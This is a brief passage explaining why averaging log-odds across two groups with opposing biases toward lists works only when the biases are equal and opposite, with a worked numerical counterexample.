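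This works only because the two biases are equal and opposite. If the groups' biases toward lists were +3 and −1 instead, their log-odds would be 4 and 0, and the average would overstate the lead by one point. Knowing the types would not reveal this error, because the votes do not determine the shared bias.
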